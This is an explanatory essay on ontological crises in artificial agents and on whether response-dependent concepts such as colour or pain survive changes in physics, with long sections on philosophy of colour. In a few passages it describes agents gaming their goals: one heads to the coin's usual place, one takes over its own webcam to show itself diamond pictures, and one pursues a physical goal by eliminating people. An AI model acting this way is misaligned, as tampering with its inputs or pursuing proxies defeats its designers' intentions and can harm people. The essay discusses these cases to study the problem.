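# Whether response-dependent value concepts survive changes in our picture of the physical world

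## How a change of world model can leave a goal without meaning

A concept is response-dependent if, by definition, whether it applies to something depends on how certain subjects respond under certain conditions. Red is the usual example. On one account, a thing is red if it looks red to people with ordinary eyesight in daylight. Other candidates are painful, pleasant, funny and perhaps fair. People use most of these words to say what they want or want to avoid, so a goal can be stated using them.

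A goal can lose its meaning when beliefs about the world change. Physicists have replaced their account of what the world consists of more than once, and may do so again. A goal stated in terms of atoms or souls depends on there being atoms or souls. A goal stated in terms of pain seems to depend on less, since people felt pain before anyone had heard of atoms and would presumably still feel it if physicists gave atoms up. Whether it does depend on less is a question in the philosophy of value. The question also concerns people who design artificial agents, because such an agent may have to pursue one goal while its knowledge grows. The problem got its name in writing about artificial agents.

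### Final goals, utility functions and ontologies

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns more, but has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. For example, someone who takes a vitamin to stay healthy and learns that it does nothing will stop taking it but still want to be healthy. A discovery that bears on the final goal itself is a harder case.

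Theorists often write a final goal as a utility function, which gives a number to each possible state of the world, higher for better. For each action *a* the agent weighs the utility U(s) of every state *s* by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

It then takes the action with the highest total. This is an idealisation, since today's models pick up their goals in training, and sometimes pick up the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to head for the place where a coin usually was instead of for the coin.

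The states in that formula come from the agent's ontology. Philosophers use the word "ontology" for the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016) explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that computer scientists use it for the way a system represents reality. In this sense, an agent's ontology is the kinds of things and states that its model of the world contains. For example, a chess program's ontology includes pieces and squares but not weather.

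The agent's first model has a set of states O₀, and the agent's utility function assigns a real number to each of them. If the evidence leads the agent to a better model with a different set of states O₁, the old function is undefined on the new states, so the agent cannot work out the sum above. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal is stated in terms of an ontology it has since replaced.

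### Temperature in a world without atoms

The term comes from de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which illustrates it with an agent that models the world using classical physics. The agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how the atoms in the region move, so its utility function takes movements of atoms as input and returns a number. Then a quantum model replaces the classical one. Atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined objects in the new model, and it may not refer to them at all, in which case the agent still has its utility function but no input for it.

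Temperature is a possible counterexample, since the concept survived the quantum revolution. Thermometers kept working, and physicists found definitions that suited the new theory. But physicists could draw on other things they knew about temperature, such as that it evens out between bodies in contact and makes mercury rise in a tube. De Blanc's agent has only the definition in terms of atoms. His remedy, which he tries out on a toy world consisting of a corridor, is to compute a map from the new states back to the old ones, and he admits that the method is ad hoc.

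The article *ontology identification* works through a similar failure in more detail. In its example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei want a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Their definition seems precise, since it says that diamond is carbon atoms, each with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. In the machine's model, every atom is a basic token, carbon is labeled 6, and each token comes with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s. A chemist who learned about nuclei would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would go on identifying diamond as before. According to the article, nobody had even a candidate formula for making a machine do the same.

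What the machine does instead depends on how its builders set up its learning. Suppose it can only consider hypotheses in which the world is made of classical atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, it will adopt the simplest of these hypotheses that fits the results, which is that an enormous computer, itself built of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the output to the machine's camera. This is silly from a human point of view, but it is the best remaining hypothesis among those the programmers allowed. The machine will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside that computer.

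Such trouble may arise even without new physics. A realistic machine would not model the world atom by atom. It would represent an aeroplane as having wings, and use atoms only for chemistry. According to the article, such a machine would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds, and so break the link between its goal and its model, long before it made any discovery in physics.

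### Tegmark's challenge

Bostrom claims that a capable agent has reason to keep its final goals. The physicist Tegmark (2014) replies in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that the same agent also has reason to improve its model of the world, and that a better model may show the old goals to be misguided or undefined. His example is an AI with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but once it has a complete scientific understanding of human beings, it finds that souls don't exist. Tegmark asks, "Now what?" He thinks the same could happen to any goal that rests on our present understanding, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

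This case is worse than the diamond machine's. Nuclei and electrons do more or less what people thought carbon atoms did, so they are an obvious replacement, but nothing replaces the soul. Pärnpuu discusses a parallel case, a machine from the Middle Ages that fights disease by killing witches, and finds it hard to say what could justify replacing the category of disease-causing witches with one of bacteria and viruses. Even that case is less severe than Tegmark's, because disease, which the machine's makers cared about, still exists to be fought.

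Tegmark then argues that evaluative words in general, such as "delicious", "fragrant", "comfortable" and "happy", trace their origin to the way evolution shaped human preferences, so there is no guarantee that a superintelligent AI would find them rigorously definable. To give such an AI a "goodness" function, its designers would need to assign a value to each of more than a googolplex (a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) possible arrangements of the particles in the universe. The vast majority contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has any experience by which to judge them. He concludes that the only goals we can now program with a guarantee that they will stay well defined are those stated purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy and entropy. He does not recommend these goals, because an AI pursuing one could probably achieve it better by eliminating us,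 and he knows of no final goal that is both definable and desirable.

The problem with "happy" in this argument differs from the problem with souls, which turned out not to exist. "Happy" lacks a precise boundary, and its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to arrangements of matter far from anything people have met. This would be true even if physics never changed again. Tegmark has given a reason to think the word is hard to program, but not that a new physics would make it any harder.

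Tegmark's confidence in physical quantities is harder to defend, because the goal that broke in de Blanc's example, a temperature that depends on the motion of atoms, is a physical one. Quantum physicists kept energy and entropy, so those have a better record than particle arrangements, the first item on Tegmark's list. Perhaps he means the quantities of the final physics. That reading fits poorly with his restriction to goals that are *currently* programmable, since nobody today can program a goal in the terms of a theory that nobody has.

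The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same objection in an email that Tegmark (2014) posted on the forum LessWrong. A utility function defined over exact physical states in the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, would fail if that theory were even slightly wrong. By contrast, people kept their intuitive grasp of happiness when they discovered that brains consist of neurons. A commenter under the post doubted that this example shows much, since humans may have no general ability to repair their goals, or none that anyone could copy into a machine. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, later examined Tegmark's challenge and three other criticisms of the standard theory of AI goals, and judged all four far from conclusive.

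### A soul counter with nothing to count

Yudkowsky had a separate answer to the soul example. In his account, a crisis occurs when the utility function cannot run on the model that best fits the evidence, or when it runs but detects nothing of value there. De Blanc's agent has the first problem. A function for counting souls might have only the second. It could search any model of the world for souls and add up their value. Given a model without souls, it would return zero, and the agent would still have exactly the same goal as before.

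That does not tell anyone what the agent will do. Let *p* be the probability that it still gives to there being souls after all, and let V(a) be the expected value of action *a* if there are. In a world without souls every action scores zero, so

EU(a) = p · V(a) + (1 − p) · 0 = p · V(a)

As long as *p* is above zero, however small, the best action is the one that makes V(a) largest. The agent then acts for the sake of worlds that it thinks are almost certainly not its own. Yudkowsky suggests as an obvious possibility that it would attend to far-fetched scenarios in which hidden souls exist and its actions could affect them. The choice of scenarios depends on fine details of how the agent ranks improbable hypotheses, which designers thinking about compassion and church attendance are unlikely to have checked. If *p* is exactly zero, all actions tie, and some feature of the program unrelated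 to souls determines the choice.

The same arithmetic applies to the diamond machine. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent that assigns zero probability to worlds made of quarks behaves just like one that assigns them all the same utility. In either case, those worlds don't affect which action the agent chooses.

Tegmark was not fully satisfied. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that if a discovery overturns an agent's whole worldview and shows that its goal was confused from the start, it is far from clear that any behaviour counts as a solution. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point, because a function that returns zero for every likely world is well defined and stable but still useless to the people who wrote it.

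### The argument from responses

Given these failures, it is tempting to state goals in concepts that do not depend on any particular physics, and response-dependent concepts look like the natural candidates. The argument for them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A concept fails when its conditions of application mention things that the new ontology lacks.
2. The conditions of application of a response-dependent concept mention only subjects' responses and whatever causes them.
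3. Any acceptable new physics must still predict those responses.
4. So response-dependent concepts still apply after the change.

The premises come from different writers with different purposes. De Blanc and Yudkowsky both state the first, but for utility functions, not for concepts in general.

Premise 2 belongs to the philosophical theory of response-dependence, whose basic equation is that *x* is F if and only if subjects S would respond to *x* with R in conditions C. The closest idea in the writing on artificial agents is de Blanc's remark that an agent could avoid ontological crises altogether if its utility function referred only to its percepts, the inputs it receives. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world behind them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, works this way: it maximises the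 values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. In the example from *ontology identification*, such an agent, when asked for pictures of diamonds, will build a device that takes over its own webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

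A goal stated in terms of what is pleasant to people depends on other people's responses, so the agent has to affect people to achieve it and cannot succeed by tampering with its own inputs. But unlike a goal defined by those inputs, it is not guaranteed to keep its meaning when the agent's model changes. The designers put the agent's input channel into each of its models. Other people are part of the modelled world, as atoms were, and nothing in premise 2 ensures that the next model will include them.

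Premise 3 has to supply that assurance. The closest statement of it is in *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky founded. The entry starts from an old rule of scientific method, known as "saving the phenomena", that a new theory must reproduce the observations people already had. Heliocentric astronomy has to explain why the Sun appears to rise and set, and whatever physicists discover next, we expect the sky to look the same colour. People's responses to things are among these observations, so an acceptable theory has to allow for them. The premise is strong for observable behaviour, such as wincing and saying that something hurts. It is less clear that a theory that predicted all of this behaviour would also have to include pain among the things that exist.

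Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the concept still applies, and an agent could accept that and stop caring. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy. A member of the species could consistently value disordered kinetic energy, because that is what warmth always was, or decide that only a basic, irreducible heat was ever worth having and lose interest. Arbital favours the first response, on the principle that new theories about what things consist of should not, by default, change our values. It presents this principle explicitly as a norm and not a prediction.

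A similar argument, from an online discussion of ontological crises, does not rely on responses. One participant observed that people think of what they want as high-level features rather than arrangements of particles, and that any physics that could implement those features would suit them. This is true of many goals, including goals about paperclips, which nobody considers response-dependent. But an abstract concept can still turn out to be empty. A soul is also a high-level feature, and no known physics implements it. The argument from responses at least offers a reason why its concepts should be more likely to survive, because any new theory has to explain the responses, whereas people could believe in souls without observing one.

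## How a concept can be fixed by responses

The idea behind premise 2 is older than the term "response-dependent". In the seventeenth century, John Locke distinguished primary qualities, such as shape, motion and number, from secondary qualities, such as colour, taste and smell. A thing has its shape whether or not anyone perceives it. Its colour, on Locke's account, is one of its "powers to produce various sensations in us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* points out that this does not mean colours exist only in the mind. A tomato really has the power to look red to people, and keeps it even in a dark cupboard. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, compares such powers to the tendency of like electric charges to repel each other, and sees no obvious reason to count them as less real.

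### The basic equation

The philosopher Mark Johnston coined the term in 1989. In Johnston's definition, a response-dependent concept is one that depends on, or is interdependent with, "concepts of our responses in certain specified conditions". The usual schema for this is again the basic equation, which owes its name to Crispin Wright:

x is F if and only if subjects S would respond to x with R in conditions C.

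This is only a template until someone fills in S, R and C, and some ways of filling it in are absurd. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a theory on which the wrong actions are those that would make J. Edgar Hoover, the longtime head of the FBI, snicker just after getting up.

The subjects S are the responders. For colour, they are people with statistically normal eyesight. In theories of value, they may be people as they are, idealised people or virtuous people.

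The response R may be a sensation, an emotion, a desire or a judgement. Wright chooses judgement, partly because he thinks that a response such as amusement already involves the relevant concept, so that someone without the concept of the funny could not be amused. David Lewis objected that if valuing something were merely believing it to be valuable, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude. Johnston raised a different difficulty, given in the lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004). A belief that tomatoes are red cannot settle which things are red unless it already has a content, which requires "red" to have some connection with things in the world already. Wright answers such worries by saying that he is describing how colours relate to judgements about them, not defining "red" in other terms. Anyone who does want a definition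 can use a sensation instead. Yates, borrowing an idea from Christopher Peacocke, writes red′ for the kind of experience people have when they look at ripe tomatoes. Red things are then those that would cause red′ experiences in normal observers under normal conditions.

For colour, Wright's conditions C are everyday ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, the surface must be in full view, fairly still, not too far away and in good light, such as the light outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must have normal eyesight, pay attention, possess the concept and have no doubt about any of this. A basic equation therefore mentions responders and conditions as well as the responses and causes mentioned in Premise 2, so a new physics has to allow for eyes and daylight as well as for things looking red. This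 requirement is modest, because talk of a cloudy noon would still make sense even if physicists gave up atoms.

The conditions in C have to be ones that a person could describe without using the phrase "whatever it takes to get it right" or anything equivalent. Nobody accepts conditions that fail this requirement, since they would make every concept count as response-dependent. For example, it is true by definition that a shape is circular if and only if we would believe it to be circular, were we perfect trackers of circularity in perfect conditions for tracking it. But this holds only because "perfect" here means "sure to get it right", which presupposes that there is something to get right, and whether a shape is circular does not depend on anyone's opinion. In the same way, something is a soul if and only if a perfect detector of souls would judge it to be one, but that equation would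 not help Tegmark's soul-saving AI.

### Which side explains the other

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Socrates thinks the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. The equation they agree on is consistent with both explanations. Colour raises the same question. Suppose normal people in good light judge a thing to be red exactly when it is red. Their judgements may determine which things are red, or people may just be good at detecting red by sight. Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast. He proposes four conditions that an equation must meet before anyone may conclude that the judgements determine which things have the property. In his view, colour meets all four and shape does not.

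The *a priority* condition is that a person who has the concept can know the equation to be true just by reflecting on it. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* supports this condition by arguing that if we had to find out whether the equation was true, we could conceive of its being false, and so of a thing that was red although our best judgement went against it. We would then be conceiving of redness as something settled independently of us. According to Wright, anyone who has the concept of red already knows that red things look red in good light to people with normal eyesight. Squares are different because people can measure whether a surface has four equal sides and four right angles, and the measurement decides the matter when it disagrees with how the surface looks. Surfaces that measure as square do tend to look square to careful observers, but people had to learn this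 from experience.

The *substantiality* condition forbids describing the viewers or viewing conditions as "whatever it takes" to get the right answer. Wright meets it for colour by specifying statistically normal viewing conditions rather than ideal ones. Yates shows that an account of shape can meet the substantiality condition or the a priority condition, but not both. One such account says that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can accurately identify shapes by sight, in conditions that suit this task. Anyone can know this by reflection, but it is trivial. If the account instead requires only that the people be statistically normal and the thing be well lit and in plain view, it is no longer trivial and may be true, but nobody could know it by reflection alone.

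The *independence* condition requires that C not presuppose any facts about which things are F. One good look is often enough to judge a colour. A square table top, however, looks like a trapezium from most chairs, so an observer has to walk round it, and it must not change shape in the meantime. This requirement assumes that the table has a shape before the observer has reached a verdict. Wright suggests avoiding the problem by stationing several observers around the table and having them all look at the same moment. He allows that this might let shape meet the independence condition, but measurement would still prevent the equation from being a priori.

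The last condition, which Wright calls *extremal*, is that there must be no better explanation of why the equation meets the other three. His example is pain. A person who has the necessary concepts is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and this equation meets the other conditions. But Wright thinks it meets them because people are infallible about their own pains. Judging that one is in pain does not make it true. So pain fails the test that red passes, even though pain is itself a response.

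It is less certain that red passes than Wright's presentation suggests. The extremal condition requires comparing explanations, and Wright's has a serious rival. Suppose people gave the name "red" to whatever property makes tomatoes and blood look as they do. Then we could know by reflection that red things look red in normal conditions, but only because of how the word got its reference. The property could be entirely independent of us. Philip Pettit and Frank Jackson hold roughly this view, described below, and Yates agrees that an a priori equation with this origin gives no support to the claim that being red depends on responses.

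Wright extends his approach to some mental states, such as intentions. Paul Boghossian objected that judgements cannot determine all the facts about the contents of minds, because a judgement has a content of its own, which the approach takes for granted. If Boghossian is right, not every concept can be response-dependent. A response-dependent concept depends partly on the minds of the responders, so a new ontology must contain those minds, or something that plays the same role, before the concept can apply to anything.

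### The chameleon in the dark

The word "would" in the basic equation creates a separate problem. For example, a red chameleon may be sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Under the equation, it is red if and only if an observer would judge it to be red in suitable conditions, which include good light. But when someone turns on the light, the chameleon changes to match the carpet, and the observer judges it to be green. The left side of the equation is true, because the chameleon is red in the dark, but the right side is false.

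According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that the chameleon was green all along makes matters worse. Before the light went on, nobody had made the judgement that supposedly settles the colour, and people knew that the animal was red. Bringing about the conditions for a good judgement can change the fact being judged, which Johnston called the problem of altering.

Wright's repair is to move the conditions to the front:

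If conditions C obtain, then (x is F if and only if S judges that x is F).

He calls this a provisional equation. When the light is on, the chameleon is green and the observer judges it to be green, so the equation is true. When the light is off, the conditions are not met, and the equation implies nothing about the chameleon's colour.

This removes the counterexample, but a provisional equation does not determine the colour of anything that nobody is in a position to see. That may not matter much to Wright, who is classifying concepts. It would matter a good deal to an agent with a goal, because a goal has to rank states of the world in which nobody is looking. Most of the arrangements of particles that worried Tegmark contain no people at all, so the provisional equation determines nothing about them. The original equation does cover them, but it relies on how people would respond if they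 were there, which means adding people to a world that had none. The more that addition would change the world, the more the case resembles that of the green chameleon.

### Concepts and the properties they refer to

So far "red" has sometimes meant a concept and sometimes a property. A concept is something people think with, while a property is a feature of things. Two concepts can refer to the same property. Being water is the same property as being H₂O, but someone can have the concept of water without having heard of hydrogen. So a concept may depend on human responses even if the property it refers to does not.

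Philosophers disagree about whether response-dependence is a feature of concepts or of properties. Richard Holton held that it is a feature only of concepts. Yates thinks that most theorists who talk about concepts are really distinguishing between properties. Simon Blackburn thought the dispute had little substance, since he regarded properties as merely the "semantic shadows" of predicates, the phrases such as "is red" that people use to describe things.

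The distinction matters, however, for a concept that has to survive a change in theory. A change in physics affects a concept through what the concept refers to, and there are at least three accounts of what that might be. Each gives the concept a different anchor, meaning something that keeps it attached to the same things while the theory changes.

### The power to cause the response

On the account closest to Locke's, "red" refers to the power itself. John McDowell wrote in 1985 that a true ascription of a secondary quality to an object is true because of the object's disposition to present a certain perceptual appearance. Johnston proposed in 1992 that redness is the disposition to look red to standard perceivers under standard conditions. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, reserves the term "response-dependent" for accounts of this form.

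A power of this kind is a higher-order property. A thing has it by having some other property, no matter which, that produces the response. A tomato may look red because of its pigments and a sunset because of the way air scatters light. If physicists replaced their whole theory of light and matter, they would explain the power differently, but the tomato would still have it. They would not need to find anything that tomatoes and sunsets have in common. To show that nothing was red, they would have to show that nothing has a property that makes it look red, and no theory that fits the evidence could show that. Of the three anchors, this one best fits the argument from responses.

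Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, gives a reason to distinguish the power from whatever underlies it. His main example is "blameworthy", which on its face means worthy of blame. Many philosophers instead use it to mean something like having acted wrongly from ill will. Smith thinks this describes what *makes* people blameworthy, not what it *is* to be blameworthy. He distinguishes three questions: what it is for something to be F, which features make F things F, and why those features have that effect. Applied to colour, the distinction means that physicists can revise the account of what makes a tomato red without changing the account of what it is to be red.

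This account seems to undermine ordinary explanations, as Johnston, who had developed it, later argued. Suppose that *q* is the case because *p* is, and that *p* is equivalent, a priori, to *p\**. Then *q* must also be the case because *p\** is. "John believes that the tomato is red because it is red" is a good causal explanation. If being red just is being such that people like John believe it to be red in good conditions, we should be able to swap one for the other. But then John believes that the tomato is red because it is such that people like him believe it to be red in good conditions, which explains nothing. The argument works only if a priori equivalents can replace each other inside an explanation, which philosophers have disputed.

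The argument does not apply to every concept. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* points out that saying a smell nauseates people because it is nauseating explains nothing in the first place, so the argument has no explanation to undermine. Johnston concluded that few of our concepts refer to powers, and that red is probably not one of them. On this view, the way of fixing a concept that holds up best against new physics may suit "nauseating" better than "red", the example philosophers have used to explain it.

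### Whatever causes the response

Pettit and Jackson prefer an account on which "red" refers to the property of things that causes them to look red, not to their power to look red. In *Response-Dependence Theories*, Pettit (2005) suggests that this might be an ordinary physical property, such as a profile of surface reflectances, the proportions in which a surface reflects light of different wavelengths. People's responses still explain why the word refers to that property rather than another.

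In rough outline, people learn "red" from examples and begin by applying it to whatever looks red to them. When they disagree, they look for a reason to discount some of their impressions, such as those of a person in coloured light, because they want the word to stand for a common feature of things and not for private impressions. They are right to discount a factor such as coloured light if doing so helps them settle on one objective property. Normal conditions are those in which no such factor is present. Theorists use a basic equation to describe what the speakers do, but the speakers need not have heard of it.

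On this account, unlike the power account, the tomato looks red because it is red, just as a plate feels hot because it is hot. If physics changes, the concept behaves like "water". If physicists found that reflectance was a crude approximation to something else, "red" would turn out to have referred to that something else all along. "Temperature" survived the quantum revolution in a similar way. According to *Are There A Posteriori Conceptual Necessities?*, Saul Kripke held that people fix what "heat" refers to by how heat feels and leave its nature to be discovered.

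But responses can fix what a term refers to only if they pick out a property, and they may not. Jackson and Pettit conceded in 2002 that observers might not converge on any property, even in conditions that independently counted as favourable. The term would then fail to refer, even though the responses existed. There could also be too many properties. Yablo's *Red, Bitter, Best*, a review of a book by Jackson, explains what Jackson would say if quite different physical properties made things look yellow on different occasions. A small number would do no great harm, since "jade" has survived the discovery that it covers two minerals. But if things that look alike in colour had no interesting physical feature in common, Jackson would have to regard colour as an outright illusion, as some philosophers of colour do. He thought this unlikely, but it is a question for physicists and vision scientists,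 and their findings could prove him wrong.

Yablo thinks the danger is smaller than it looks. Round things also vary endlessly in their microphysics, and nobody concludes that they have nothing in common. Someone who does not assume that physics supplies the only natural way to sort things can say that red things simply have redness in common. This would protect the concept well, but it gives up much of the account's appeal, which was that "red" referred to something a physicist could recognise.

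So premise 2 does not quite fit this anchor. The premise allows a concept's conditions of application to mention responses and "whatever causes them", but on the present account that phrase has to refer to something, and it might fail to. For example, a soul was once a candidate for whatever causes people to think and move.

### Response-enabled concepts

Yablo described another possibility in 2002, using the word "oval". A thing is oval if its shape would strike us as egg-shaped, given the eyesight we actually have. One could in principle state this condition in purely mathematical terms, and a being with enough mathematics and a complete record of what people call oval could apply it without seeing anything. But the formula would be long and arbitrary, and mathematicians would have no reason to single it out. Human vision makes this collection of shapes stand out from countless others.

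Yablo calls such concepts response-enabled. Our responses select the property, and after that they have no say in which things have it. One of his examples is the figure with the equation

(x² + y²)² − (x² − y²) = 5

which looks roughly like an egg. Suppose that people had grown up with sharper eyes, and that small departures from the shape of an egg bothered them. The figure would not have looked egg-shaped to them. Yablo insists that it would still have been oval, because its shape would have been the same.

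"Sweet" seems to work differently from "oval". *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* says that brownies would not be sweet if our taste were different, but eggs would still be oval if our eyesight were different. The paper turns this contrast into two definitions, in which a possible world is a complete way things might have been.

- *Response-dependent:* in any possible world, x is sweet if and only if people in that world would judge it to be sweet in conditions C.
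- *Response-enabled:* in any possible world, x is oval if and only if x has some natural property B such that, in the *actual* world, people in conditions C judge things with B to be oval.

Philosophers use the word "actual" to make an anchor rigid, so that changes in the responders cannot shift it. The paper compares this to the way a description can fix who a name refers to. Someone may explain who Aristotle was by calling him Alexander's teacher, but Aristotle would still have been Aristotle if he had never taught Alexander.

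This anchor withstands new physics better than Pettit and Jackson's in one respect. The property B can be messy, so the anchor still works if we fail to find a single cause behind the responses. But B has to consist of something. For "oval" it consists of geometry, and physicists could unsettle the concept only by giving up shapes at the scale of eggs. For another concept, B might consist of features that a later theory dropped. Someone would then have to work out which features of the new theory made up the same collection, with only human responses as a guide, because nothing else had ever unified the collection.

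"Oval" may not be a good example. David Chalmers suspects that the word may carry a geometrical understanding, in which case people could know by reflection that Yablo's figure is oval. He accepts that other terms might work as Yablo describes. He also notes that if it had turned out that a different shape gave people the experience of an oval, "oval" would have meant that shape. So the property is independent of our responses only once we have settled which world is actual.

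### Less objective than what?

Philosophers who developed the idea of response-dependence began with the thought that colours, flavours and values are in some way less objective than shape, mass and motion. Ralph Wedgwood argues that the standard definitions, those of Johnston, Pettit and Wright, all fail to capture this thought. He would define response-dependence by the essence of a property, that is, by what it is to *be* that property. On his definition, properties rather than concepts are response-dependent, though, as Yates notes, Wedgwood does not hold that such a property must be a disposition.

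The complaint is easiest to see in Pettit's case. If "red" refers to a reflectance, then redness is as objective as mass, and only our way of picking it out involves us. The same is true of "oval". But a way of picking out a property is not enough for the argument from responses, which is meant to show that a concept will still apply whatever physicists discover. If the concept refers to a property with a physical nature of its own, physicists can discover that there is no such property. So even if we know that a concept is response-dependent, in the sense of having an a priori basic equation, we also have to know what it refers to before we can conclude that it will survive.

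## Colour as the test case

Philosophers usually test theories of response-dependence on colour, and the history of colour bears on whether response-dependent concepts survive changes in physics. In the seventeenth century, scientists began to describe matter using only properties such as shape, size and motion, leaving out colour. People went on sorting fruit by colour. Philosophers still disagree about whether people's concept of colour stayed the same, though there is much less disagreement about how the eye works.

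### How the eye reduces a spectrum to three numbers

The light that reaches the eye from a tomato is a mixture of wavelengths. A physicist can describe it by its spectrum, a long list of numbers giving the amount of light at each wavelength. The eye records much less, because people see colour with only three types of cone cell in the retina, which are most sensitive to short (S), medium (M) and long (L) wavelengths. Each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths, but its output is a single quantity, the total amount of light with each wavelength weighted by the cone's sensitivity to it. A bright light at a wavelength that barely affects the cone can therefore produce the same output as a dim light at a wavelength that affects it strongly.

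So the brain has three numbers to work with for each part of a scene. Two lights with different spectra look the same if they produce the same three numbers, and vision scientists call such lights metamers. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, report that metamers are probably uncommon among natural objects but modern colour technology produces many near matches between physically different things.

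A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that light comes in only four bands of wavelength, and that the cones have these sensitivities:

| Cone | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Light A has the spectrum (6, 2, 6, 3), and light B has the spectrum (3, 8, 2, 5). To find each cone's output, multiply the amount of light in each band by the cone's sensitivity and add up the results:

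- *Light A:* S = 2·6 + 1·2 = 14; M = 1·2 + 2·6 + 1·3 = 17; L = 1·6 + 2·3 = 12
- *Light B:* S = 2·3 + 1·8 = 14; M = 1·8 + 2·2 + 1·5 = 17; L = 1·2 + 2·5 = 12

The spectra differ in every band, but both lights give (14, 17, 12), so they look the same. Changing A into B means altering the four bands by (−3, +6, −4, +2), and for each type of cone the gains cancel the losses. Half of that change would also go unnoticed, so the light (4.5, 5, 4, 4) matches the other two. A real spectrum has far more than four bands, so real lights can differ in many more ways that nobody can see.

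Suppose physicists adopt a new theory of light and start counting packets of light in each band instead of measuring energy. In band 1, each old unit of energy equals two packets, so the first number for light A goes up from 6 to 12. But an S cone must then be half as sensitive to each packet as it was to each unit, so its output is still 1·12 + 1·2 = 14. A more radical theory might not use wavelengths at all, but it would still have to predict that the two lights match, because people can see that they do.

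A change in the eye, by contrast, can stop the lights from matching even though the lights stay the same. If a second observer's L cones had the sensitivities (0, 0, 2, 2), their output would be 2·6 + 2·3 = 18 for light A and 2·2 + 2·5 = 14 for light B. The colours would shift too. Byrne and Hilbert describe a simplified version of the standard theory, in which a thing looks reddish if the L output is higher than the M output and greenish if it is lower. If we apply this rule to the invented numbers, both lights look greenish to the first observer, because the L output of 12 is lower than the M output of 17. To the second observer, light A looks slightly reddish (18 against 17) and light B still looks greenish (14 against 17).

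People with normal eyesight do differ in this way. In one experiment that Byrne and Hilbert cite, 50 people picked the wavelength that looked purely green to them, with no hint of blue or yellow. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a shift of 15 nanometres is enough to make a pure green look distinctly bluish or yellowish. Most variation of this kind comes from pigments in the lens and retina, but some comes from the cones. A common genetic difference gives people one of two L-cone pigments, whose peak sensitivities are 5 nanometres apart. The lens also yellows with age, which makes purple things look redder.

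So a claim that two things match in colour can survive any change in how physicists describe light, but it is incomplete until someone specifies whose colour vision is the standard. The argument from responses predicts both results. However, the example only concerns which things look alike, and it leaves open whether a tomato really has the quality it appears to have.

### The quality that Galileo took away

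If redness is the power to look red, the new science never threatened the concept of red. McDowell, who defended a view of this kind, called it a "gratuitous slur on perceptual common sense" to suppose that ordinary people believed anything about colour that science could refute.

Galileo thought that colours, tastes and smells were mere names as far as the objects were concerned, and that if there were no living creatures, "all these qualities would be wiped away and annihilated". Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, argue that he was right. In their view, a tomato seems to have a simple quality spread over its surface, but we have learned from science that there is no such quality, so visual experience of colour involves "widespread and systematic error". Philosophers call this position eliminativism.

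Much of their argument concerns how colours look. When someone turns on the light in a dark room, the colours of the furniture seem to have been there all along. Boghossian and Velleman argue that if colours looked like powers to affect us, they would seem to come on with the light. After-images are a further difficulty. A person who has looked at a bright flash may see a red spot floating in the air, and its colour is the same quality that cherries seem to have. But the spot doesn't look like a lasting object that other people could see in good light, so it cannot look as if it has the power to appear red to them.

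They also argue that the dispositional account leads to an infinite regress. Suppose that for a fire engine to look red is for it to look as if it has the power to look red. To see it as red and not blue, a person must then see it as having the power to look red and not the power to look blue. But these powers differ only in that one is a power to look red and the other a power to look blue, and the account was supposed to explain the difference between looking red and looking blue. Applying the account again to explain that difference raises the same problem.

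Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, reply that the regress is harmless. If redness just is the power to look red, then the ever-longer phrases all refer to one property, and anyone who sees that property has already done everything the series requires. The circle would matter only if the dispositional account were meant to explain redness to someone who didn't know what it was. Their own objection is that nobody has given a good reason to believe the account. Square things tend to look square, but few people conclude that being square is a power to look square. Byrne and Hilbert ask why colour should be any different, and call this Berkeley's Challenge, after George Berkeley.

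Wright would answer that people can check a shape by measuring it but have no such check on colour. Byrne and Hilbert accept that colour has no independent test but deny that this makes colours depend on us, any more than temperature depends on the thermostats that detect it.

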